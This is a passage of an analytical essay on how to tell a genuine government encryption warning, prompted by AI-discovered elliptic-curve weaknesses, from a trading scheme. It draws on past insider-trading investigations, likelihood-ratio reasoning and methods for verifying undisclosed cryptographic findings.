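A search for early trading in the encryption affair could reasonably cover fifty or more assets: bitcoin, a dozen other digital currencies, the shares of exchanges, security companies and AI developers, and the funds that hold them. The secret talks began in the summer, so any trading day since then might also seem relevant. Such a search would almost certainly find something striking even if nobody had cheated. The prices of real assets also move together, so false alarms would tend to come in clusters that look like a coordinated scheme.

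Investigators can limit false alarms by choosing the assets, dates and measure before looking at the data, or else by requiring stronger evidence. To keep the probability of even one false alarm near 5 per cent across 3,000 readings, they should ignore any reading that would occur by chance more often than once in 60,000 tries.

A very active trader creates the same problem. Wise (2026) reports in *Did insiders short oil before Trump backed down on Iran?* that Bloomberg counted nearly 28,700 trades by Trump or his money managers from 2025 through the first half of 2026. That is more than 75 for every day the stock market was open, so some were bound to come shortly before an important announcement. To show that he or his managers used inside knowledge, an investigator would have to find that the trades before announcements did better than the rest.

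### Federal Reserve decisions

Researchers can reduce the risk of mistaking coincidence for early trading by studying many announcements of the same kind. *Can information be locked up?* (Bernile, Hu and Tang, 2016) tests whether anyone traded on 126 Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, made between 1997 and 2013, in the 30 minutes before their release. The Fed let accredited journalists see each decision during that time so that they could prepare their reports, but barred them from passing it on.

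They first separated the surprises from the rest. From the prices of futures contracts on interest rates they worked out what investors expected, and they counted a decision as a surprise if it missed that by at least an eighth of a percentage point. Only 25 did. They then measured trading in a widely used futures contract on the American stock market with

order imbalance = (B − S) / (B + S),

where B is the volume of trades that buyers initiated and S the volume that sellers initiated. If buyers start 550 trades and sellers 450, the imbalance is 0.10. The data did not record who had started a trade, so the researchers inferred it from whether the price had just risen or fallen. To find the abnormal part, they compared each imbalance with the same half-hour on up to 21 earlier trading days.

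Before the Fed's surprises, the abnormal imbalance in the direction of the coming news was 8.4 to 9.4 percentage points higher than before its other decisions. Most of the difference appeared between 20 and 10 minutes before the release. The researchers found nothing unusual in the half-hour before the journalists' access was supposed to begin, and nothing before official figures on jobs, prices or economic growth, which journalists also saw early. Prices alone did not show a statistically significant abnormal return before the surprises, so an ordinary event study would have missed the pattern.

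The estimated profits range from $4.5 million to $210.5 million. The lower estimate assumes that only the excess of one side's trades over the other's was informed, while the higher one assumes that informed traders were on the winning side of every transaction, which is implausible.

Bernile and colleagues could not tell how the information got out. A journalist might have leaked it, or a Fed insider might have waited for the half-hour when journalists would be the obvious suspects. The early trades might instead have come from skilled forecasters, although forecasters would have had little reason to wait for that half-hour.

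Elsewhere, forecasting is a more serious alternative to leaks as an explanation for early trading. *Price Drift Before US Macroeconomic News* (2017) found that prices began moving in the right direction about 30 minutes before some economic releases, accounting for about 40 per cent of the total price adjustment on average. Its evidence fits a mixture of leaks and better forecasts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) describes research in which public information helped to predict the announcements. A trader who had analysed that information well could look the same as one who had been tipped off.

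The encryption warning is harder to study than a Fed decision. It was a single unscheduled event, so researchers can't compare it with warnings that were expected.

### Bank rescues

The clearest evidence about political connections comes from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), through which the US government put money into banks during the financial crisis. In *Political connections and the informativeness of insider trades*, Jagolinzer, Larcker and colleagues studied directors and executives who traded shares in their own institutions. They counted a board member as connected if he or she had worked for the Federal Reserve, the Treasury, Congress or a bank regulator. They then tested whether the insiders' trades predicted the shares' later performance.

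While the government was handing out the money, connected insiders traded abnormally 30 days before their banks received funds, and their trades predicted which way the market would move on news of the payment. The link was strongest for insiders with recent, direct government connections.

The study is persuasive because the effect was absent in cases where it should not appear. *Political Connections and the Informativeness of Insider Trades*, the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, reports no similar result for insiders without connections, for banks that received nothing, for other periods, or around ordinary events such as earnings announcements. If connected directors were just better investors, their skill should have shown up in those comparisons too.

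A separate study, *Political connections and informed trading*, also found that insiders' purchases before the rescue predicted abnormal returns at connected banks but not at others. The study used a freedom-of-information request to find out how much each bank had asked for. At connected banks, insiders had bought more where the government later granted a larger share of that amount.

These results make it likely that some insiders traded on what they had heard from officials, but do not show which ones did. A director with a good trading record might have been lucky, and only evidence about what he had been told could settle that. The results are based on company insiders' public trading reports, and no comparable record exists for most of the government employees and AI researchers who could have sold bitcoin in December.

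### Airline options before 11 September 2001

Suspicious trading can also turn out to be innocent. Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Los Angeles Times' *Options Exchange Joins Trading Probe* relayed a Bloomberg report that three trading days before the attacks, the volume of puts on United Airlines' parent company had been 285 times the average. That day, 6 September, those puts outnumbered calls by more than 20 to one. On 10 September, puts on American Airlines' parent outnumbered calls by six to one. Hijackers crashed two planes from each airline. When the stock market reopened, United's shares fell by 43 per cent and American's by 40 per cent.

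The SEC, the FBI and the exchanges then looked for the buyers. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, the investigators examined more than 9.5 million transactions in 103 companies and 32 funds, and found an explanation for every suspicious trade.

- One American investment adviser had bought 95 per cent of the United puts on 6 September, because it expected airlines to do badly. It also bought 115,000 American Airlines shares on 10 September, which lost a great deal of money.
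- A newsletter sent to investors on Sunday 9 September had recommended the American puts. Of 28 buyers whom the SEC interviewed, 26 gave it as their reason.
- A New York hedge fund that bought over a third of the United puts on 7 September also owned 29,000 of the airline's shares, and it lost $85,000 overall when the market reopened.
- A wealthy European made $5 million by betting against the American market from an offshore account. He had lost $8 million on the same kind of bet in the previous six months.

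Two years after the Commission reported, Poteshman (2006), in *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, compared option trading before the attacks with a long record of ordinary activity. He found unusually high put buying, which was consistent with people having known about the attacks in advance. His result does not contradict the Commission's. Unusual volume sometimes has innocent causes, so the investigators' knowledge of who placed the orders and what else those people owned is better evidence of whether the traders had advance knowledge.

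The Commission's reasoning would need changes before anyone could apply it to the encryption affair. Finding a large American hedge fund behind a trade was reassuring because such a fund was very unlikely to be working with al-Qaeda. But the same fund could easily know an official or an AI researcher, so investigators would have to check its messages and meetings as well as its reputation.

### Short selling before 7 October 2023

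Law professors Jackson and Mitts (2023) reported in *Trading on Terror?* that short selling of the main fund that holds Israeli shares rose sharply days before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. The Times of Israel's *Hamas may have profited from Oct. 7 assault with informed trading* dates the peak to 2 October. Short selling that day far exceeded its level during several earlier crises, including the 2014 war in Gaza. Jackson and Mitts looked at a fund because other research suggested that informed traders increasingly hide their bets in linked securities such as funds.

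They also wrote that short sellers had made 3.2 billion shekels, about $859 million, on 4.43 million shares of Leumi, Israel's largest bank. The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange pointed out that it lists prices in agorot, which are hundredths of a shekel. L'Orient Today's *Tel Aviv bourse says no unusual trading ahead of Oct 7* reported that the potential profit was therefore 32 million shekels. A simple check would have caught the mistake, since the first figure implied a profit of more than 700 shekels per share, many times the share price.

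The exchange disputed the units, and its head of trading, Yaniv Pagot, also said he saw nothing unusual in the two months before the attack. He said that short positions in Leumi had grown by some 4.5 million shares in the week ending 21 September and then held steady.

Jackson and Mitts issued a corrected version of the paper on 7 December, three days after the date on the original, according to Full Fact's *Headline about Israelis selling shares ahead of 7 October attack is fake*. Mitts replied in a statement to CBS News that tens of millions of shekels was still a large profit, and that Israel's regulator had not examined the short selling of the fund or the short-dated options.

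His objection is fair, because trading in Tel Aviv cannot explain a spike in short selling of an American fund. But the spike is weak evidence by itself, because dealers often sell fund shares short briefly to fill a customer's purchase, and a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone expected the price to fall. Jackson and Mitts could not check whether that happened here, because they had no access to the traders' identities.

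### Tariffs in 2025 and oil in 2026

On 9 April 2025 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by more than 9 per cent after Trump suspended most of his new tariffs. Market watchers noticed a burst of call-option buying shortly before the announcement, and Democratic senators asked the SEC to investigate. But the buyers had public reasons for optimism, including Trump's own advice that morning to buy and a false report of a suspension that had sent prices soaring two days earlier. The buyers' names and messages, which are not public, might show whether any of them knew more than the public did.

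An innocent explanation is harder to find for the oil trades of 23 March 2026. Before dawn, traders sold contracts for at least 6 million barrels of oil within two minutes, more than 8.5 times the typical volume, according to Anadolu Agency's *US market regulator appointee halted probe into oil trading* (2026). More than $2 billion of S&P 500 futures changed hands at the same time. About 15 minutes later, Trump withdrew a threat to strike Iranian power plants, and oil prices fell by as much as 14 per cent.

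TRACE International's *Questions Mount Over an Investigation of Oil Futures Trades* (2026) puts the bets on falling oil at more than $500 million. Anyone who sold that much and bought it back at the lowest price would have made about $70 million. On 7 April somebody placed a similar bet of nearly $1 billion before a ceasefire announcement.

The March trades are suspicious because they combined simultaneous bets on falling oil prices and rising shares, which fits news of peace. A large oil trade alone might come from an airline or an oil producer with ordinary reasons to make it. Tim Skirrow of the consultancy Energy Aspects thought that "either someone got very lucky or knew something". Anyone who did know need not have been an American official, since foreign governments and mediators may have known too. Wise notes that Trump Media sells traders a fast feed of the president's posts. That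 could explain a trade made seconds before most people had read a post, but probably not one made a quarter of an hour earlier.

Nobody has published how often such surges occur when no news follows. Suppose, for illustration, that two happen at random in each 115-hour trading week. The chance that one falls in the half-hour before any particular announcement is a little under 1 per cent. Over 40 important announcements about the war, the chance of at least one such coincidence is about 30 per cent. A second well-timed trade in April makes luck less likely, but a proper test would also count the announcements with no unusual trade before them.

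The CFTC could go further than this. Its analysts identified the traders and referred the matter to enforcement staff, but Bloomberg reported in October that Mel Gunewardena, an adviser to the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, had ordered them to withdraw the referral. Later that month, Selig said enforcement staff were examining the trades (Turner, 2026, *Michael Selig says Cftc Enforcement Division Oil Inquiry examined 6 million barrels*). The reported order is a good reason to doubt the agency's independence, but it is not evidence about what the traders knew.

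### What only regulators can see

In most of these disputes, outsiders could see that a trade was unusual but not who had made it.

| Evidence | What the public can see | What regulators can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Prices, volume and the number of contracts outstanding | The buyers, and the holders of large positions |
| Short sales | Totals, often after a delay | The accounts and brokers behind them |
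| Futures | Prices, volume and weekly totals for broad groups of traders | Each large trader's identity, positions and profits |
| Prediction markets | Prices and, on some sites, every account's bets | The account holder's name and source of money |
| Bitcoin | Transfers between addresses | Exchanges' customer records, where the law reaches them |
| Messages and calendars | Almost nothing | Whatever a subpoena or search warrant covers |

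The CFTC already collects some of this information routinely. CFi.CN's *CFTC 工作人员被要求撤回可疑石油交易分析报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's article, reports that CFTC analysts compiled the day's profits and losses after the March trades and based their referral on when the trades were made and who made them.

The 9/11 Commission's staff thought that illicit trades in American securities would almost certainly come to light, because every trade leaves a record that the SEC can easily obtain. Even if a chain of shell companies hid the owner, the unexplained trade would stand out. Investigators can be less confident about bitcoin, since an insider could have sold it on a foreign exchange that has little information about its customers or refuses to cooperate. An insider who used futures to bet on a fall would not have had to move any coins, so the blockchain would not record the bet. But the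 CFTC could find her name if she used an American futures exchange.

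## What evidence would separate a genuine policy from a trading scheme

A warning can be correct even if an official illegally trades on it. For example, an NSA analyst who sells bitcoin futures before an honest announcement that encryption is vulnerable commits a crime, but the encryption still needs to be replaced.

| | Nobody traded early | Somebody traded early |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | A genuine policy | A genuine policy with a leak, or a true warning timed to suit a trader |
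| **The danger is false or inflated** | An honest mistake, or a pretext for something other than profit | A leak of a mistaken warning, or a scheme to move prices |

A warning that somebody invented and issued for money can only belong in the bottom right box. But a case can also fall in that box when the trader had nothing to do with the warning.

### Updating on a suspicious trade

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if explanation A is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if explanation B is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

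odds after = odds before × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B).

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds as they were.

This example uses invented numbers. Officials issue 1,000 security warnings, 50 of which they made up. Insiders trade ahead of 20 per cent of the real warnings and 80 per cent of the made-up ones, because people who make up a warning often want to profit from it. A suspicious burst of trading appears before 70 per cent of the warnings that insiders trade on and, by coincidence, before 10 per cent of the others.

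| | Warnings | Insiders traded | Burst caused by insiders | Burst by coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 950 | 190 | 133 | 76 |
| Invented danger | 50 | 40 | 28 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 | 161 | 77 |

Of the 238 warnings with a burst of trading, insiders traded on 161, so seeing a burst raises the probability of a leak from 23 to 68 per cent. Only 29 of the 238 are false, so the probability that officials invented the danger rises from 5 to 12 per cent. A burst is 7 times as likely when there is a leak as when there is not (70 per cent against 10), but only 2.6 times as likely when the danger is invented as when it is real (58 per cent against 22), because information about real dangers leaks too.

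Better evidence about the trade would not much change the chance that a warning is false. If a trader confessed to having inside knowledge, the investigator could narrow the cases to the 230 warnings that insiders traded on, but only 40 of those (17 per cent) are false.

The result depends most on how often insiders trade on real warnings. If they did so only 2 per cent of the time, a confession would raise the probability of an invented danger to 68 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate, but the study of Federal Reserve decisions and the conviction of the drug agency's chemist suggest that true government secrets do reach the market. The trader's job also matters, because a bet by the official who wrote the warning would be much stronger evidence of a scheme than a bet by a contractor who had seen a draft.

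### How strongly each kind of evidence discriminates

Judges usually look for pretext in how officials behaved. An inquiry into a possible trading scheme also needs evidence about the danger and who profited.

| Evidence | What it helps to decide | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dated records from before the announcement | Whether the danger came before the policy | Strong, if somebody outside the agency can confirm the dates |
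| Discovery by separate teams | Whether the danger is real | Strong, if they found the same flaw without contact |
| Costly action by people who know the facts | Whether the danger is real and serious | Strong once they have paid the cost, moderate while they have only promised to |
| Agreement by bodies with no stake | Whether the danger is real | Strong if they checked the finding, weak if they heard about it in a briefing |
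| A restriction that fits its reason | Officials' motive | Weak when it fits, moderate against them when it does not |
| Conduct after prices move | Officials' motive | Weak |
| Trading and disclosure records | Whether anyone profited | Very strong on profit, weak on the danger |

Investigators can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If ten experts base their opinions on the same NSA announcement, those opinions provide little more evidence than one of them would.

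### Records from before the warning

Some evidence of concern about encryption became public before the government's warning of 2 December. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes The Information's article of 30 November on OpenAI's pause. The article reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, since a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He named several topics, including discrete logarithms, the problem that makes elliptic-curve cryptography hard to break. OpenAI was therefore holding back its own research before the warning moved any prices.

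Other dates, including the date of the NSA's request, come from unnamed sources. According to *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026), the New York Times reported on 7 December that the weakness involves elliptic curves, and the companies found it in October and November. VandeHei puts the start of the private talks in the summer, before that discovery. Both accounts could be right if the early talks were about the models' general progress in mathematics.

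If memos or emails confirmed these dates, it would be very hard to believe that officials had invented the danger to move prices in December. But an early discovery would also have given insiders more time to trade. A large bet against bitcoin in October would be more suspicious than the same bet on 1 December, when Chen's instruction was public knowledge.

### Discovery by two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers "separately found weaknesses", but they don't say these were the same weaknesses. If both found the same flaw, each company's work supports the other's. If they found different flaws, outsiders have only one company's word for each, plus any checks the government made. It would still be an odd coincidence for two competitors to make serious mistakes of the same kind within a few months.

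A warning from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, might offer some independent support. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported on 6 December that the foundation had called one cryptographic system vulnerable to today's computers and urged people to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash, a privacy service that uses it. The foundation said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Its warning is credible because it could damage confidence in the foundation's own network. But nobody has said which elliptic curves the AI companies' findings affect, so the two weaknesses may be unrelated.

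### Costly action

A company that knew the danger was false would have little reason to rebuild its own systems in a hurry. To meet their new deadline of mid-2027, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to divert skilled engineers and risk outages. So far they have mostly just promised to do the work, but outsiders will be able to check part of it, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption methods it offers.

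Google has set an even firmer date, according to int08h. It plans to have Chrome stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve, from 15 March 2027. Some of these authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, will have to replace important keys within months. Google will get the complaints if websites stop working.

Neither plan proves that the new findings are serious. Google had already set itself a 2029 deadline because of quantum computers, and companies that sell security services can profit from a general rush to replace encryption. But a real discovery explains the sudden move to earlier dates much better than a scheme to trade bitcoin, which would not have required Google or the AI companies to change anything.

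### The British and NIST responses

The most useful support from outside the US government came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery "is new" and "is valid" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He also said it affects algorithms in use and is "not in the same ballpark" as the papers Anthropic had published that week.

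The centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, also reports that the NSA briefed it. Whitehouse did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the result themselves, though they could have, since the centre belongs to GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency. If they did, his word "valid" is strong evidence. If they relied on the briefing, it mainly shows that the NSA told its closest ally what it told the public. That is still some evidence, because an agency that deceived GCHQ about mathematics would risk exposure and a partnership it depends on.

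Britain's actions suggest the danger was less urgent than the NSA's language implied. The NCSC responded to the American advisory by pointing organisations to its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. His response is good evidence that the danger was not invented, but American officials may still have exaggerated it.

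NIST's statement is weaker support than it appears. When NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its standards, it referred to "the recent research results reported by Anthropic". Soghoian argues that this seems to mean Anthropic's published papers, not the findings that the companies disclosed privately. If so, NIST has not publicly confirmed the secret weakness. It did urge organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to new encryption, and according to Soghoian it will soon set earlier dates for retiring the old methods. Knowledge of the weakness would explain these steps, but so would concern about quantum computers alone. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, so it is not independent of the administration.

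The Times' report about elliptic curves supports how *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) interprets the NSA's advice. But one of the newspaper's sources said only a weaker version appeared to be exposed, and the Times could not establish how severe the problem was.

### Fit, and what happened after prices moved

The instruction fits its stated reason fairly well, though this is only weak evidence that officials were honest about it. Officials who feared that attackers would get the findings reportedly asked the companies to stop producing more, then urged everyone to replace the affected encryption. Matishak and Martin describe NSA guidance that also told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove particular methods.

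The secrecy of the pause is more informative, because a request that nobody hears about does not move prices. Somebody who wanted bitcoin to crash could have leaked the request weeks earlier. The pause therefore makes little sense as market manipulation, although people who knew about it could have traded on the secret.

A trader behind a false alarm would want prices to recover, so a sudden change of message deserves attention. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, says Cloudflare's Matthew Prince walked back his first alarming post and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. An executive who realized he had frightened people would do the same, so this is very weak evidence of wrongdoing.

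The joint statement of 5 December gave insiders another chance to trade. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of it, then fell back to about $43,200 by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Someone who knew when the statement would appear could have made about 3 per cent in three minutes without borrowing money. An inquiry that looked only for bets placed before 2 December on a fall in price would miss such a trade.

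The lack of published evidence against any insider is only slightly reassuring, because the relevant records are mostly private.

### The companies' consultation with the government

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials about their disclosures, so they are not fully independent sources. The Rupture Brief complains that knowledge of these flaws is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

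The invented example shows how much this objection matters. After the suspicious burst of trading, the probability that the danger was false was 12 per cent. Suppose that two rival companies would both publicly confirm a real danger 60 per cent of the time, and a false one only 2 per cent of the time if officials had no influence over them. Their confirmation would cut the 12 per cent to about half a per cent. If consultation made them five times as likely to confirm a false danger, the figure would fall only to about 2 per cent. Their confirmation would then be much weaker evidence, but still useful.

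Several facts suggest that the government's influence was limited. Officials had reportedly asked the companies to slow legitimate research, but the companies used the same statement to argue against doing so. Anthropic is still fighting the Pentagon in court and would gain a good deal by exposing a fake warning. Since it now has public shareholders, it could also face lawsuits for inventing a discovery. But both companies need the government's goodwill for future releases, and they benefit when people believe their models can do remarkable mathematics.

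The objection is much stronger when it concerns timing and wording. Officials and companies may have agreed on a date or a frightening phrase for reasons they have not disclosed, and their joint support doesn't rule that out. To check, outsiders would need the drafts and the messages about when to publish them.

The evidence as a whole makes it very unlikely that the danger was invented. It is less conclusive about whether the danger was exaggerated, and it gives almost no indication of whether one person with early knowledge placed a bet.

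### The same evidence in June

The June order to Anthropic is better documented. Lutnick's letter has a date and a time, and outside experts have read Amazon's report on the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's warning also went against its own financial interest, because the company is a major investor in Anthropic. This is good evidence that the weakness existed.

The evidence that it justified the order is much weaker. Other models could do the same tasks, the government has not published its own tests, and the order fitted its stated reason badly. These failings are grounds to doubt officials' judgement and to ask whether they wanted to discipline the company, but they don't suggest a trading scheme. Anthropic was not yet publicly traded in June, so someone who knew about the order early could not simply have bet against its shares. They could have traded Amazon or Google shares,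 but Anthropic had only a small effect on those prices. The request to OpenAI offered even less opportunity to trade, since OpenAI was also private.

### Proving a finding without publishing the method

A company can show that it has found a weakness without explaining how the attack works. Each way of doing so has a cost.

**Breaking a challenge key.** An independent group publishes a public key whose private key nobody knows, and the company works out the private key. Anyone can check the answer in moments. The Canadian company Certicom published a series of such puzzles for elliptic curves in 1997. In 2002, a team solved one with a 109-bit key, using about 10,000 computers for 549 days.

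The best general attack on an elliptic curve with an n-bit key takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps. A 160-bit puzzle therefore takes about 2<sup>80</sup> steps, nearly 50 million times as many as the 109-bit one. If Anthropic solved it in a week, few people would doubt that it had a new method. The puzzle would have to use the type of curve that the method affects, so attackers would learn where to look. A failure would prove little, because a discovery can seriously weaken encryption and still need too much computation to demonstrate.

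The company can publish a sealed commitment to its findings. It writes them down, adds a long random number, and runs the document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. At first it publishes only the fingerprint. When it later releases the document, anybody can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the company has not changed the text. The random number stops people from guessing the contents and checking their guesses against the fingerprint.

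Publishing a commitment of this kind costs almost nothing and gives attackers no help. But it does not show that the findings are correct until the company releases them, and a commitment published now could not prove what the company knew in October. The company could also seal several contradictory documents and open only the convenient one, so an independent body should register each commitment. Officials could use the same method for a future warning by sealing its planned date and the list of people who know about it. That would later help investigators tell whether somebody had changed the date or left a name off the list.

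A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it has a solution without revealing it. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* describes how Google used one in March 2026 for a quantum attack on elliptic curves. The company claimed that its method needed only 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Earlier estimates were at least 20 times higher.

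A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan then found that the first version of the proof could "prove" false claims. For example, it accepted an attack that performed none of the necessary logical operations. Google corrected the flaw in mid-April, but the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. The method is promising, but outsiders must check the proof system as carefully as the claim. Announcing that a solution exists may also encourage others to find it.

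Outside experts with security clearances could review the withheld findings and publish a short verdict on whether they are correct, roughly how much an attack would cost, and whether the official warning described them fairly. Anthropic has already sought outside review of its published papers on lattice cryptography, sharing the results with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) then explained that the new attack needed vastly more computing than the best earlier ones.

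Reviewers need to be free to disagree in public. Soghoian understands that people who know about the findings have had to promise secrecy and could lose access if they speak out. An agreement should therefore guarantee in advance that reviewers can publish their verdict, even if it is embarrassing. Each reviewer also adds to the number of people with valuable inside information, so the agreement should forbid reviewers to trade in assets that the verdict could affect.

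None of these methods would show whether anyone traded early. Finding that out requires comparing the list of people who knew in advance with trading records.

### Inspectors general and Congress

The NSA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, can read classified files, interview employees and demand documents from companies. The office is therefore well placed to find out when the agency learned of the findings, who chose the date of the warning and who knew about it beforehand. It can also refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. Its main weakness is that the president can dismiss the inspector general. Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general from various agencies in a single night in January 2025.

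Congress does not depend on the president in the same way. The intelligence committees can examine the findings and the messages about the pause in secret. Other committees can demand trading records from exchanges and ask the financial regulators what they have found. The danger is that no single committee will learn both when an official was told the secret and what he traded.

Before anybody looks at the trading data, the committees could have the intelligence side list everyone who knew of the findings and when each person learned of them. The regulators could then search those people's accounts, and their close relatives' accounts, for trades made after those dates. This would take longer than searching the whole market for unusual trades, but it would produce far fewer coincidental matches. It could also clear innocent people without telling the public what the weakness is.
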